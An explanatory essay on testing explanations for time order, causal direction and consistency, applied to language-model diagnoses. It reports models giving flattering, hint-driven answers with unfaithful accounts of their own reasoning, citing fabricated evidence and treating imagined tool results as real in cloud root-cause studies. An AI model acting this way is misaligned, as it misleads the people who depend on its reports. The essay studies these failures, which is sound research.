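# How to test whether an explanation is true: time order, causal direction, consistency and physical grounding

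## What makes an explanation true

An explanation answers the question of why something happened. Police explain a road accident by the driver's speed and the ice on the road, and geologists explain the extinction of the dinosaurs by the impact of a large asteroid. Each explanation names certain facts as the causes of a target event, the event being explained. It is true if those facts are true and they caused the target event. The facts can be true without having caused the event, as when a driver speeding on an icy road crashes because a tyre burst.

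Philosophers have argued for most of a century about what it means for one thing to "bring about" another, and doctors have had to settle the question in practice whenever a disease appeared alongside a suspected hazard. The same question now applies to explanations from language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text. They produce explanations on demand, and people tend to find those explanations convincing.

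### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation can be true, plausible, faithful or useful, and the example of a car that won't start shows how these differ. Suppose the owner tells a language model that the car makes a clicking noise on a cold morning, adds that it is probably the battery, and asks what is wrong. The model answers that the battery is flat. When asked how it reached that answer, it writes that clicking in cold weather is the usual sign of a flat battery. In fact, the starter motor has failed, and the model answered "battery" because the owner had suggested it, just as it would have answered "fuel pump" if the owner had suspected that instead.

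The battery explanation is false but plausible, meaning that people find it convincing whether or not it is true. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a plausible explanation as one "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". The model's account of its own answer is also plausible, but it is not faithful. A faithful explanation names what produced the answer, which here was the owner's hint. If the model had written that it said "battery" because the owner did, its account would have been faithful even though the battery was fine. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) write in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models can give a wrong answer with an account that correctly reflects how they reached it.

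An explanation's usefulness depends on the audience. A mechanic's remark that the solenoid contacts no longer close would be true but would not help most owners. The false battery explanation might help if it led the owner to call someone who also tests the starter motor. Plausibility depends on the audience too. A lay reader may accept a medical explanation because of its technical vocabulary, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, but a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning.

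Researchers disagree about how useful a model's explanation of its answer can be if it is unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that, despite doubts about their faithfulness, models' explanations helped people predict the models' answers when the question changed, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers changed it. The two positions are compatible. An owner who believes the model's explanation about clicking will correctly predict that it will answer "battery" for the next clicking car, but will predict the wrong answer the first time somebody mentions the fuel pump.

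### An event in the world, or the model's own answer

The car owner asked two why-questions, and different facts determine whether their answers are true. The first was why the car wouldn't start. Its answer is true if the named part had failed and that failure kept the engine from starting, which a mechanic can check without knowing anything about language models. The second was why the model's reply included the word "battery". Its answer is true if it names whatever in the input or the model's computation produced that word. When the event being explained is a model's output, an explanation is true if and only if it is faithful.

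There is reason to doubt a model's account of its own reasoning. The model generates that account by the same process as its answer, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it has no access to information about that process. A fluent account is therefore not evidence of introspection.

The two targets are easy to confuse when a model explains a person's decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three achievements: predicting what someone will choose, writing a sensible rationale for the choice, and explaining it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a man will turn down a gamble and writes that he fears losses. Risk aversion, a simple rule of thumb or the wording of the offer could each have produced the same refusal. The model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, might be faithful to the model's computation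 and still be wrong about the man. Wang proposes asking whether a weaker system, one that predicts the choice and then writes a rationale for it, would have done equally well on the same evidence. If so, the evidence supports only the claim that the model can predict the choice and write a sensible rationale for it.

### From laws to causes

The modern philosophical debate began with the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim stated in 1948. ("Nomological" means, roughly, "lawful".) On their account an explanation is an argument with the target event as its conclusion:

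L₁, …, Lₘ (laws of nature)
C₁, …, Cₙ (particular conditions)
therefore E (the target event)

Hempel's idea was that an explanation shows that the event was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws. A description of the event must follow logically from the premises, all of which must be true. At least one premise must be a law, and the argument must fail without it. For example, a sample of gas expanded because somebody heated it at constant pressure and all gases expand when heated at constant pressure. Even if every member of a certain school board is bald, that generalisation does not explain why one of them is bald, because it is an accident and not a law.

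An argument can meet all these requirements and explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives a well-known example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant; John Jones is a man who regularly takes them; therefore John Jones fails to become pregnant. The premises are true, the generalisation has no exceptions, and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not the reason he fails to become pregnant. Salmon concluded that irrelevant premises are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Other arguments reverse the causal direction, as when someone derives the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow.

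Salmon first tried to repair the account with probabilities. A factor would count as explanatory only if it changed the probability of the outcome within the relevant group:

P(pregnant | man, takes pills) = P(pregnant | man) = 0

Probabilities correctly exclude the pills from the explanation, but they cannot always distinguish one causal structure from another. If B causes both A and C, the three variables show the same pattern of dependence as they would if A caused B and B caused C.

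Most philosophers concluded that an explanation has to cite causes, at least when it explains an event. One objection to Hempel was that "my knee hit the desk and tipped over the inkwell" explains the spill without mentioning any law. He replied that the sentence implies one. That may be right, but it only defends the need for a law, and the birth control case shows that a law is not enough. Some philosophers also hold that science contains non-causal explanations, but that dispute matters less for judging why a particular fire, illness or answer occurred.

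### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

If explanations have to cite causes, some way of writing causes down is needed that does not reduce them to statistics. The usual tool is the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops. A small example comes from Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. A house has caught fire. R records whether its roof was thatched, D whether there was a drought, and F whether it burned, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. The graph is

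R → F ← D

An equation states how the causes combine. Suppose a house burns (F = 1) exactly when it has a thatched roof (R = 1) and there is a drought (D = 1). Suppose also, for illustration, that half of all houses have thatch, one summer in five has a drought, and the two are independent. On average, one house in ten then burns each summer.

With these numbers it is possible to ask three different kinds of question.

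- **Observation.** What does one fact indicate about another? A burned house was certainly thatched: P(R = 1 | F = 1) = 1.
- **Intervention.** What happens if somebody sets a variable from outside, leaving the rest of the system alone? Putting thatch on a house chosen at random gives P(F = 1 | do(R = 1)) = 0.2, the chance of a drought. Setting fire to houses at random does nothing to their roofs, so P(R = 1 | do(F = 1)) stays at 0.5. Observation gave 1 for the same pair of variables.
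- **Counterfactual.** What would have happened in this very case, had something been different? Take a slate-roofed house that stood unharmed through a drought. Had it been thatched, it would have burned for certain. The answer is 1 and not 0.2, because the drought is a known fact about that summer and stays fixed.

Formally, an intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. To evaluate a counterfactual, we first work out what the known facts imply about the particular case, then intervene.

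An explanation of a single event needs the third kind of answer. The simplest version is the "but-for" test, which counts the thatch as a cause of this fire if the house would not have burned without it. The test fails when either the thatch or the drought would have been enough on its own, because removing just one changes nothing and so neither counts as a cause. Harding and colleagues count both as causes in such a case, because each would have made the difference if the other had been absent.

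A neighbour who knows only that the roof was thatched, the summer was dry and the house burned cannot tell which equation is right, because the fire could have required thatch alone, drought alone, both together or either one. More data of the same kind may not help. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) describes the general result that several causal models can make the same predictions about everything anyone observes but different ones about interventions and counterfactuals. An explanation can therefore match every observation and still have the causes wrong.

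### What the hearer already believes

Even someone who knows the whole causal graph has to choose which causes to mention. People may explain a forest fire by the lightning that started it, although oxygen was also a cause. Lee and colleagues connect this to a finding from psychology that people prefer abnormal causes, the ones that could easily have been otherwise.

Some philosophers think such choices are part of what an explanation is. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this one and not its neighbour, or why now and not last week, and the person asking decides what would count as a relevant answer. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that, with no limit on relevance, the position of the stars could "explain" the hour of a person's death. A defender can reply that current science rules out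 astral influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the theory then relies mostly on current science to determine what is relevant. Van Fraassen's rules still require the answer to be true.

Harding and colleagues hold that "F because X" is true only if X was an actual cause of F. How good the explanation is depends on how much better the hearer can expect to do after hearing it. In their fire example, the neighbour also has a thatched roof and is wondering whether to replace it. Replacing it always scores 0, while keeping it scores +1 if drought alone causes fires and −1 if thatch plays any part. He thinks the four possible equations are equally likely, so keeping the thatch has an expected score of (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5.

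Suppose it took both thatch and drought. Then "because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true, and each rules out one of the man's four possibilities. The first lowers the expected score for keeping the thatch to −1, which is the correct figure. The second raises it to (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33, which makes the worse choice look better than before. So the first explanation is much more useful to him, although both are true.

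The example also gives a reason to keep truth as a separate requirement. Suppose instead that thatch alone was responsible. Blaming the drought is then false, and if the neighbour believes it, he will cross out the only correct equation on his list. He cannot recover it by reasoning about the remaining three, however carefully he does so.

Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, also start from counterfactuals and argue that a good explanation must take account of how strongly the listener already believes each fact it could include. This is sensible advice about which facts to pick, but the facts must still be true. Suppose a woman back from Rome explains her tan by the trip. A friend who already knew about the trip learns nothing from this, but her explanation is still true. If it rained in Rome all week, her explanation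 is false, even if her friend doesn't know about the rain.

### Explanations that contain known falsehoods

Some scientific explanations use assumptions known to be false, which is awkward for the view that an explanation must be true. Physicists explain why heating a sealed gas raises its pressure by treating the molecules as points that exert no forces on one another, though they know molecules have size and attract each other. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that some such falsehoods are indispensable and that their falsity is no defect, and concludes that scientific understanding does not have to be true to the facts.

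Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, accepts that defenders of truth have neglected such practices but thinks they have several plausible replies. One appears in *Understanding Realism*, which argues that scientists can gain accurate understanding from inaccurate models. Another is that the understanding comes from the true parts of a model, and the false parts only make the work convenient.

These replies are persuasive for the gas. The physicist's claim that hotter molecules move faster and strike the walls harder and more often is true. The physicist openly treats the molecules as points to simplify the explanation, and doesn't ask anyone to believe that they are. But if a simplification leaves out the actual cause, or the speaker presents it as fact, the explanation is false in the ordinary sense.

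### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

Doctors had to deal with these problems before philosophers had agreed on a theory of causation, because decisions about factories could not wait. In *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine in London, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) asked when a doctor who sees that an illness goes with an exposure may conclude that the exposure causes it. He offered nine things to consider.

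| Viewpoint | Question | Hill's example or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the illness among exposed people? | Lung cancer killed cigarette smokers at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, but a weak association can also be causal |
| Consistency | Have different people found it in different places and times? | 36 separate inquiries linked smoking with lung cancer |
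| Specificity | Does it affect particular people and particular diseases? | Milk spread many different diseases, so this can mislead |
| Temporality | Which came first? | Early disease may change a patient's diet, and not the reverse |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more illness? | Exposure is often hard to measure |
| Plausibility | Does known biology offer a mechanism? | It depends on the knowledge of the day |
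| Coherence | Does a causal reading conflict with established facts? | Missing laboratory evidence does not cancel evidence from patients |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the illness? | Possibly the strongest support, but only occasionally available |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused similar harm? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence against another drug would do |

Hill was convinced that plausibility is something "we cannot demand" of an explanation. A prize-winning essayist in the nineteenth century thought it absurd that a ship's passenger could catch typhus from vermin on the bodies of the sick, but body lice do carry typhus.

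Consistent results can also be misleading. Hill borrowed an example in which researchers ask hospital patients about recent troubles at home, comparing people with perforated ulcers to people with simple hernias. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital at once for a perforated ulcer, but he can postpone a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will therefore report more domestic crises even if such crises never cause ulcers, and exact repetitions of the study will produce the same result. Hill gave more weight to similar results from quite different methods.

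Bradford Hill ended by warning that there were no hard-and-fast rules. None of his nine viewpoints could prove or disprove causation, and "none can be required as a sine qua non". They could only help judge whether any other explanation fits the facts equally well or better. Many readers still treated the list as a checklist. *Unraveling Causality* argues that people are wrong to keep calling it the "Bradford Hill criteria".

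People often correct Hill's statement that none of his viewpoints can be required by adding an exception for temporality. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* attributes this exception to Hill, but it is not in his sentence. There is still a good case for the exception if it applies to the events and not to the evidence. A cause cannot come after its effect, but a doctor may have no reliable record of which came first, and an explanation can be true even if no one can date its parts.

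### The conditions and their limits

Causal explanations of events can therefore face several tests:

- No stated cause comes after its effect.
- Each causal claim runs in the right direction, from cause to effect.
- The stated causes connect to the target event and are enough to account for it, given the background facts.
- The causal claims hold in other contexts where the relevant background facts are the same.
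- Everything the explanation asserts is physically possible and fits the recorded evidence.

The same conditions apply when a model explains its own answer. The answer is the target event, and the factors named in the explanation must have influenced the answer.

No single condition is enough to make an explanation true, and some are necessary only when applied carefully. For example, thatch can correctly explain a fire in a dry summer even if it fails to produce one in a wet summer. A failure in another context therefore counts against an explanation only if nothing else that matters has changed. A true explanation may also conflict with the record because the record is wrong, or with accepted physical limits because someone has misjudged them.

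An explanation can meet all of these conditions and still be false. Suppose an investigator reports that a house burned down because a spark from the chimney landed on its dry thatch. Sparks come before fires and can ignite thatch, other houses have burned that way, and nothing in the file contradicts the report, but a guest's cigarette may still have started this fire.

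## Breaking an explanation into claims that can be checked

The investigator who blamed a spark for the house fire made four claims: a spark left the chimney, it landed on the thatch, the thatch was dry, and the fire started there. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be false while the rest are true. Listing the claims in an explanation therefore makes it easier to test.

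### The checkout case

Suppose an online shop's monitoring system records four events one afternoon:

- 14:02: an engineer changes a database setting.
- 14:05: the database's delay in answering rises from 20 to 200 milliseconds.
- 14:07: customers start getting errors at checkout.
- 14:11: a memory alert fires on the payment host, the computer that runs the payment software.

The shop asks a language model why checkout failed. It answers that a memory leak on the payment host slowed the database, and so checkout failed. (A program has a memory leak when it keeps taking up memory and never releases it.)

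To split this answer, begin with the target event and give it a time: checkout errors start at 14:07. Then look for the other events, which often hide inside verbs. "Slowed the database" reports a slowdown and also claims that the leak caused it. Draw an arrow for each causal link:

memory leak → database delay → checkout errors

Checking each arrow means asking how the cause would produce the effect (the mechanism) and what else must be true for it to do so (the background conditions). The model's answer depends on both but gives neither. The last step is to mark a claim as observed if a record states it and as inferred if somebody had to work it out.

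| No. | Claim | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment host had a memory leak | Event | Inferred from the 14:11 alert |
| 2 | The leak began before the database slowed at 14:05 | Time | Implied, with no record |
| 3 | The database slowed down | Event | Observed at 14:05 |
| 4 | The leak slowed the database | Causal link | Inferred |
| 5 | Low memory on the payment host can hold up the database | Mechanism | Implied, with no record |
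| 6 | Checkout failed | Target event | Observed at 14:07 |
| 7 | The slow database made checkout fail | Causal link | Inferred |
| 8 | Checkout waits for the database and gives up after a time | Mechanism | Implied, with no record |
| 9 | Nothing else slowed the database at that moment | Background condition | Implied, with no record |

Only claims 3 and 6 appear in the records. The records include a memory alert but no entry showing a leak. The alert shows that memory use crossed a threshold, which a rush of orders could also cause. Similarly, a "database timeout" entry in the checkout log shows only that the checkout software wrote that message, and the fault may be somewhere other than the database.

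Listing the records that the explanation leaves out also helps. This one leaves out the 14:02 setting change, which is directly relevant to claim 9.

An explanation could be split into claims indefinitely, but a sensible place to stop is when each claim could be shown false by a single piece of evidence. Each claim should also make sense on its own, so "the database slowed down" is better than "it slowed down".

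A reasoning trace needs two more columns, one for the step at which each claim appeared and one for whether the model later withdrew it. If the model can use tools, such as a log search, a result counts as observed only if the tool returned it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), a University of Waterloo study of cloud computing failures, found traces in which a model assumed what a tool would have returned and then treated the assumption as fact.

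The method also works on a model's explanation of how it reached its answer. Suppose the model's output also includes the claim that it identified the payment host as the cause because the memory alert was the most severe. The shop can look up whether that alert was the most severe. But the claim that the alert's severity led the model to its answer is an inferred causal link, and the shop's records contain no evidence for or against it.

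### A person, a judge model or a fixed format

A careful person is the best choice for breaking a single important explanation into claims. A person can notice what is missing, such as the setting change. But people fill gaps from their own knowledge without realising it. For example, an engineer who knows that checkout waits for the database may not write down claim 8.

The main drawback is the time it takes. Riddell and colleagues read 170 outputs to list common failures, starting with 30 and adding seven batches of 20, and they acknowledge that this sample may have missed rare ones. They then labeled 3,073 traces. At fifteen minutes each, those would have taken one person about 768 hours, or 19 working weeks.

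They used GPT-5 for this as a judge model, a language model that grades the output of another. Its rubric defined each failure and set the order of the checks. For each piece of evidence a trace cited, the judge searched the alerts up to three times for the same component, measurement and time. If it found nothing, it had to quote the claim, write that there was no match and mark the evidence as fabricated. Requiring a quotation is good practice for human readers too, because it lets someone else check the label.

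A judge model is cheap to run and applies the same questions to every trace, but the rubric limits what it finds. In this study, once the judge found fabricated evidence behind a diagnosis, it skipped the remaining checks on that diagnosis, including those for time order and causal support, so the study may undercount errors in both.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, used a judge model more cautiously. They first had it report any problems it found, grouped those problems into 12 types, and then ran it again with only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had mistaken a symptom for the root cause. People verified every classification, which makes the labels more trustworthy but brings back much of the human work.

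The remaining option is to have the model write its claims in a fixed format as it goes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, placed models in a simulated laboratory where a hidden set of equations linked the properties of crystals. A model could study past measurements and change the properties of one crystal, and then had to predict the resonance frequency of another. At each step it filled in five fields:

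- **Memory:** a running summary of the work so far.
- **Thought:** the reason for the next action.
- **Past data:** every measurement to date, copied forward and extended.
- **Hypothesis:** the causal arrows, the equation for frequency and the numbers in it, with unknown numbers left blank.
- **Experiment:** the property to change next and its new value.

A program turned each hypothesis into a causal graph and compared it with the true one. If an entry broke the rules, such as by naming a nonexistent property, the program returned the error and prompted again, up to twice.

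This format separates observation from inference. In the checkout case, the four records would go under past data and the two arrows under hypothesis. The experiment might be to restart the payment software and watch the database's delay.

The separation also makes it easy to check the hypothesis against the recorded data before the final answer. Yang and colleagues found that failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted the model's own recorded data. When they added this check, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on graphs with four variables rose from 48% to 60%. The test had 50 such graphs, so the gain is about six more correct answers, and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

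A fixed format can also show how much a correct answer leaves out. Given only observations on graphs with six variables, GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its F₁ score for recovering the causal graph was only 0.47. F₁ combines the share of stated arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that the model stated. Every arrow the model stated was real, but it found less than a third of the real arrows. It found all the arrows leading into frequency, which it needed for the prediction, and missed most of the others.

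The drawback is that someone must decide in advance which entries the form will have. A form with entries only for the payment host, the database and checkout would have no place for the setting change. CausaLab's format also has no separate field for background conditions.

Filling in a form may also make the model reason less well, according to earlier research cited in *Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026), the master's thesis behind the Waterloo study. The Waterloo models therefore wrote their final answers in free text, and another model call converted the answers to a fixed format. Conversion can change what an answer claims, so the judge first compared the two versions.

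When there are many explanations to check, the most practical approach is to use a fixed format if the variables are known and a judge model if they aren't, and to have people check a sample in both cases.

### What the Waterloo study found

Root cause analysis is the search for the original fault behind a failure. It is difficult in cloud systems because a fault in one program can produce symptoms several programs away. Riddell and colleagues used records from two such systems, with 152 faults in one and 148 in the other. Experimenters had caused the faults deliberately, so the correct cause of each failure was known.

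Each model received the alerts and could consult a map of how the system's parts were connected. It had to give three ranked diagnoses, each with a faulty component, a type of fault, a path from the fault to the symptoms and a justification. The researchers tested six open models in 48,000 runs, which took 228 days of computing time.

The study compared three ways of using the model. In the single-pass version, the model received everything at once and answered. In the tool-by-tool version, it alternated between reasoning and looking things up. In the plan-first version, it wrote a plan and then carried it out, revising it along the way.

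The best model included the right component and fault type among its three diagnoses in only 36% of cases on the easier system and 9% on the harder one. Random guessing would have scored 6% and 0.4%.

Riddell's thesis gives the percentage of judged traces with each of the 16 failures:

| Failure | What went wrong | Single pass | Tool by tool | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential insufficiency | Real evidence was too weak for the claim | 85.3 | 85.1 | 69.8 |
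| Spurious causal attribution | Neither the alerts nor the map supported a causal link | 83.9 | 72.5 | 60.2 |
| Fabricated evidence | The model cited an alert or record that did not exist | 51.8 | 44.1 | 45.1 |
| Unjustified specificity | The model blamed one copy of a program without evidence singling it out | 37.7 | 29.4 | 24.3 |
| Metric interpretation error | The model misread a measurement, such as "down" as "high" | 31.1 | 27.5 | 30.2 |
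| Arbitrary evidence selection | The model chose alerts for no good reason | 27.9 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Temporal misordering | A stated cause came after its effect | 26.3 | 22.6 | 15.8 |
| Internal contradiction | Two statements could not both be true | 14.6 | 15.4 | 27.9 |
| Confused provenance | The model blamed the component that reported the symptom | 13.5 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Invalid inference | The model committed a logical fallacy, such as post hoc reasoning | 11.6 | 21.4 | 20.2 |
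| Arithmetic error | The model miscalculated | 5.2 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Anchoring | The model settled on one diagnosis too early | 3.5 | 23.8 | 18.0 |
| Excessive speculation | Guesswork took the place of checking | 0.3 | 22.2 | 20.9 |
| Failure to update | The model kept a claim that later evidence contradicted | 0.1 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Repetition | The model repeated itself without progress | 0.0 | 25.3 | 25.9 |
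| Simulated results | The model treated an imagined tool result as real | 0.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 |

The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, a summary of the project, describes fabricated evidence and evidential insufficiency as the most common failures. But spurious causal attribution is much more common than fabricated evidence in every column of Riddell's figures.

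The rate of spurious causal attribution was high even though the rubric was lenient about it. The judge was instructed to accept speculation that fitted the alerts and the map. In the rubric's example of a failure, a model attributes delays in a shipping program to disk activity on one machine, on the false premise that the program runs on that machine. Claim 4 in the checkout case would fail in the same way if nothing connected the payment host's memory to the database.

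The plan-first column shows lower rates of spurious attribution and temporal misordering, but planning may not have improved the reasoning. With that method, the two smallest models had execution errors in 77% and 87% of runs, and a run that ends without a diagnosis contains no causal claims for the judge to fault. The columns also cover different models, since one of the six could not use tools and ran only in the single-pass version.

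### Which failures went with wrong answers

The researchers compared the share of correct answers in traces with and without each failure. The difference was large for four failures: anchoring, repetition, arbitrary evidence selection and failure to update. When one of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely.

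Temporal misordering and spurious causal attribution were not among the four, but the scoring makes this a weak reason not to test for them. An answer counted as correct if any of its three diagnoses was right, and a failure counted if it appeared in any of the three. A model could therefore get credit for a sound first diagnosis and have a failure recorded for a careless third. Riddell and colleagues use this to explain why confused provenance and evidential insufficiency went with *more* correct answers. A diagnosis could also name the right component and fault for bad reasons, because the accuracy score did not cover the causal explanation.

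The judge was also instructed to treat the correct answer as context only, which implies that the judge could see it. This may have made the judge more likely to find fault with the reasoning behind wrong diagnoses. If so, the failures predict wrong answers less well than the study reports.

### How much a check of 30 traces can show

To assess the judge, two of the researchers independently reviewed 30 of the traces it had labelled. They report an agreement of 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by luck:

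κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters each mark temporal misordering in 26% of traces, they would agree by chance on 0.26² + 0.74², or about 61.5%, of the labels. If they actually agree on 97%, kappa is (0.97 − 0.615)/(1 − 0.615), or about 0.92, which is very high agreement.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, but the paper does not specify whether the figure compares the two reviewers with each other or with the judge. The University of Waterloo describes it as validation of the judge against human labels. If it instead compares the two reviewers, it shows that the definitions were clear to them but gives little evidence about the judge. Both reviewers also co-wrote the study, and outsiders might read the definitions differently.

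Even on the more favourable reading, 30 traces are too few to test the judge on each failure separately. At the rates in the table, about six or seven would contain temporal misordering, and only one or two would contain a failure to update. A judge that missed a third of temporal misorderings would still catch seven out of seven about 6% of the time, since (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06. The check therefore makes it unlikely that the labels are mostly wrong, but it cannot show that 26.3% is accurate to within a few points.

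A better check would sample traces for each type of failure, for instance 50 that the judge marked for temporal misordering and 50 that it did not. People who had not seen the judge's labels would then classify the traces, and the researchers would report the results separately for each type.

### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

The six models were versions of Llama, Qwen, Command R+ and DeepSeek-R1 with between 3 and 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and none was a frontier model. The study used open models because companies often want to keep such data on their own machines. The judge was a stronger model than the ones it graded.

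Kim and colleagues tested five other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, on 335 cloud incidents, for a total of 1,675 runs. The models mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9% of runs and made a timestamp error in 23.3%. A timestamp error means that the model examined the wrong period, mostly because it confused time zones. A model can do that without claiming that a cause followed its effect, so the 23.3% measures something different from Waterloo's similar rate for temporal misordering.

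Newer models that reason before answering may do much better. In *Compositional Investigation*, Dhatri C and Yashwanth had six models diagnose and repair five faults that spread across several programs. An automated test checked each repair by trying to reproduce the fault, so the result did not depend on a judge model. The three versions with reasoning repaired all five faults, while the three without it repaired one each.

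Five faults are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the gap is a good reason not to apply Waterloo's percentages to current models. A successful repair is strong evidence that the model found the fault, although the test did not grade the model's causal claims.

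## Testing the order of events in time

In the checkout case, claim 2 was that the memory leak began before the database slowed down at 14:05. If the leak began at 14:06, it was not the reason the database slowed, even if the leak was real and low memory does hold up databases. The condition is that no cause begins after its effect:

start of cause ≤ start of effect

The rule compares when the cause and the effect began, because many causes are still going on when their effects appear. Rain that lasts from noon until three can flood a cellar at one. The explanation must also specify which change it explains. A rush of customers at 14:10 cannot explain why checkout started failing at 14:07, but it might explain why the number of failed payments doubled at 14:12. Someone who recorded the event only as "checkout failures" could wrongly reject the second explanation.

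### Whether a cause has to come first

The rule lets a cause and its effect begin together. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect* that the cause must come earlier. Suppose a cause could produce its effect at the moment it came into existence. A cause that existed for a while before acting would then need something else to set it off, so it would not be the whole cause. Every whole cause would therefore act immediately, as would its effects in turn, and all of history would happen at the same moment. Hume added that a reader who found this argument unconvincing could simply assume it was right, because the matter was "of no great importance".

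Immanuel Kant's *Second Analogy* gives examples of causes that exist at the same time as their effects. A hot stove warms a room, and a lead ball makes a hollow in a cushion for as long as it lies there. Kant thought that most causes in nature are simultaneous with their effects, but that a cause still comes first in the order of time, even if no time passes between the two. The ball comes first in this sense because laying a ball on a smooth cushion produces a hollow, but a hollow does not produce a ball.

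One reply is that these cases contain a delay too short to notice. When a railway engine pulls a carriage, the coupling stretches a little, so the carriage starts moving slightly after the engine. Huemer and Kovitz (2003), in *Causation as Simultaneous and Continuous*, answer that the laws of classical physics contain no such delay. Newton's second law, F = ma, relates the force on a body to its acceleration at the same moment.

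Huemer and Kovitz also trace the error in Hume's argument to his belief that time consists of indivisible moments, each with a next one, so that an effect could occupy the moment right after its cause. If time is continuous, there are further moments between any two, so no moment has a next one. An effect that came later than its direct cause would then come after a gap, and the cause would be acting when it no longer existed. Huemer and Kovitz conclude that direct causes are simultaneous with their effects. Causal processes can still take time, because a force that acts for a minute changes a body's speed throughout that minute.

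Other philosophers have gone further and defended backward causation, in which an effect precedes its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) dates the modern debate to 1954, when Michael Dummett defended the idea and Antony Flew argued that it was self-contradictory. Two years later, Max Black made what became known as the bilking argument. Suppose a magician predicts coin tosses so well that the later toss seems to cause the earlier prediction. After he predicts heads, anyone can pocket the coin, and the prediction will then have occurred without its supposed cause.

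Defenders of backward causation reply that this rules it out only when somebody interferes. They also distinguish changing the past, which nobody can do, from influencing it, which would mean that a later cause helped make the past what it was.

In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) imagined a tribe whose young men travel for two days, hunt lions for two days and travel home for two. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after the fourth. One objection is that the last two days of dancing are pointless, since the men have already been brave or cowardly. A fatalist could use the same reasoning against going to a shelter in an air raid, because the bombs will either kill you or they won't. Dummett thought that if the argument fails for the shelter, it fails for the dance. A better challenge is to have the chief dance after observers have reported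 that the men were cowards. Even that might not settle the matter, since a snake might bite him before he could start, or the observers might turn out to have lied.

*The impossibility of backwards causation* uses special relativity to argue that Dummett failed to show that an effect can precede its cause. Huw Price has defended backward causation in physics, where he thinks it could resolve several puzzles about quantum mechanics.

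None of this supports blaming a slowdown at 14:05 on a leak that began at 14:06. Dummett himself held that the link between causation and the direction of time has a real basis in nature. He asked readers to picture an apple's fall in reverse. The apple starts to roll, gathers speed, bounces higher and higher and snaps onto a branch. Explaining this by earlier events would require an astonishing coincidence among the molecules of the soil. In ordinary cases, such as database faults and house fires, earlier events explain later ones. If the stated cause in such a case begins after its effect, either the explanation is false or one of the times is wrong.

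The dispute about simultaneous causes matters more in practice, because it is a reason not to reject a proposed cause merely for starting in the same minute as its effect.

Some everyday explanations only seem to put the cause after its effect. A shop's website may slow down at 14:05 "because of" a sale that opens at 15:00. Customers who had read about the sale before 14:05 caused the slowdown by visiting early.

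### Placing the events on a timeline

Most events last for some time, so it is safer to give each one a start and an end than a single moment. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen showed that any two such intervals are related in exactly one of 13 ways. The last column below shows the result of applying the rule about beginnings to each relation.

| Relation of X to Y | What it means | Could X have made Y begin? |
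|---|---|---|
| Before | X ends before Y starts | Yes |
| Meets | X ends exactly when Y starts | Yes |
| Overlaps | X starts first and ends partway through Y | Yes |
| Finished by | X starts first and they end together | Yes |
| Contains | X starts first and ends last | Yes |
| Starts | They start together and X ends first | Yes |
| Equals | They start and end together | Yes |
| Started by | They start together and Y ends first | Yes |
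| During | X starts after Y and ends before it | No |
| Finishes | X starts after Y and they end together | No |
| Overlapped by | X starts partway through Y and ends after it | No |
| Met by | X starts exactly when Y ends | No |
| After | X starts after Y has ended | No |

"Yes" means only that the timing allows it.

The next step is to derive the relations that the explanation implies but does not state. If A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C. Other combinations leave several possibilities, such as when A overlaps B and B overlaps C. If A lasts from 1 to 4 and B lasts from 3 to 7, C could start at 3.5, 4 or 6, so A could overlap C, meet it or come before it. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) worked out all 169 combinations of two relations in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* and found that 97 leave only one possibility.

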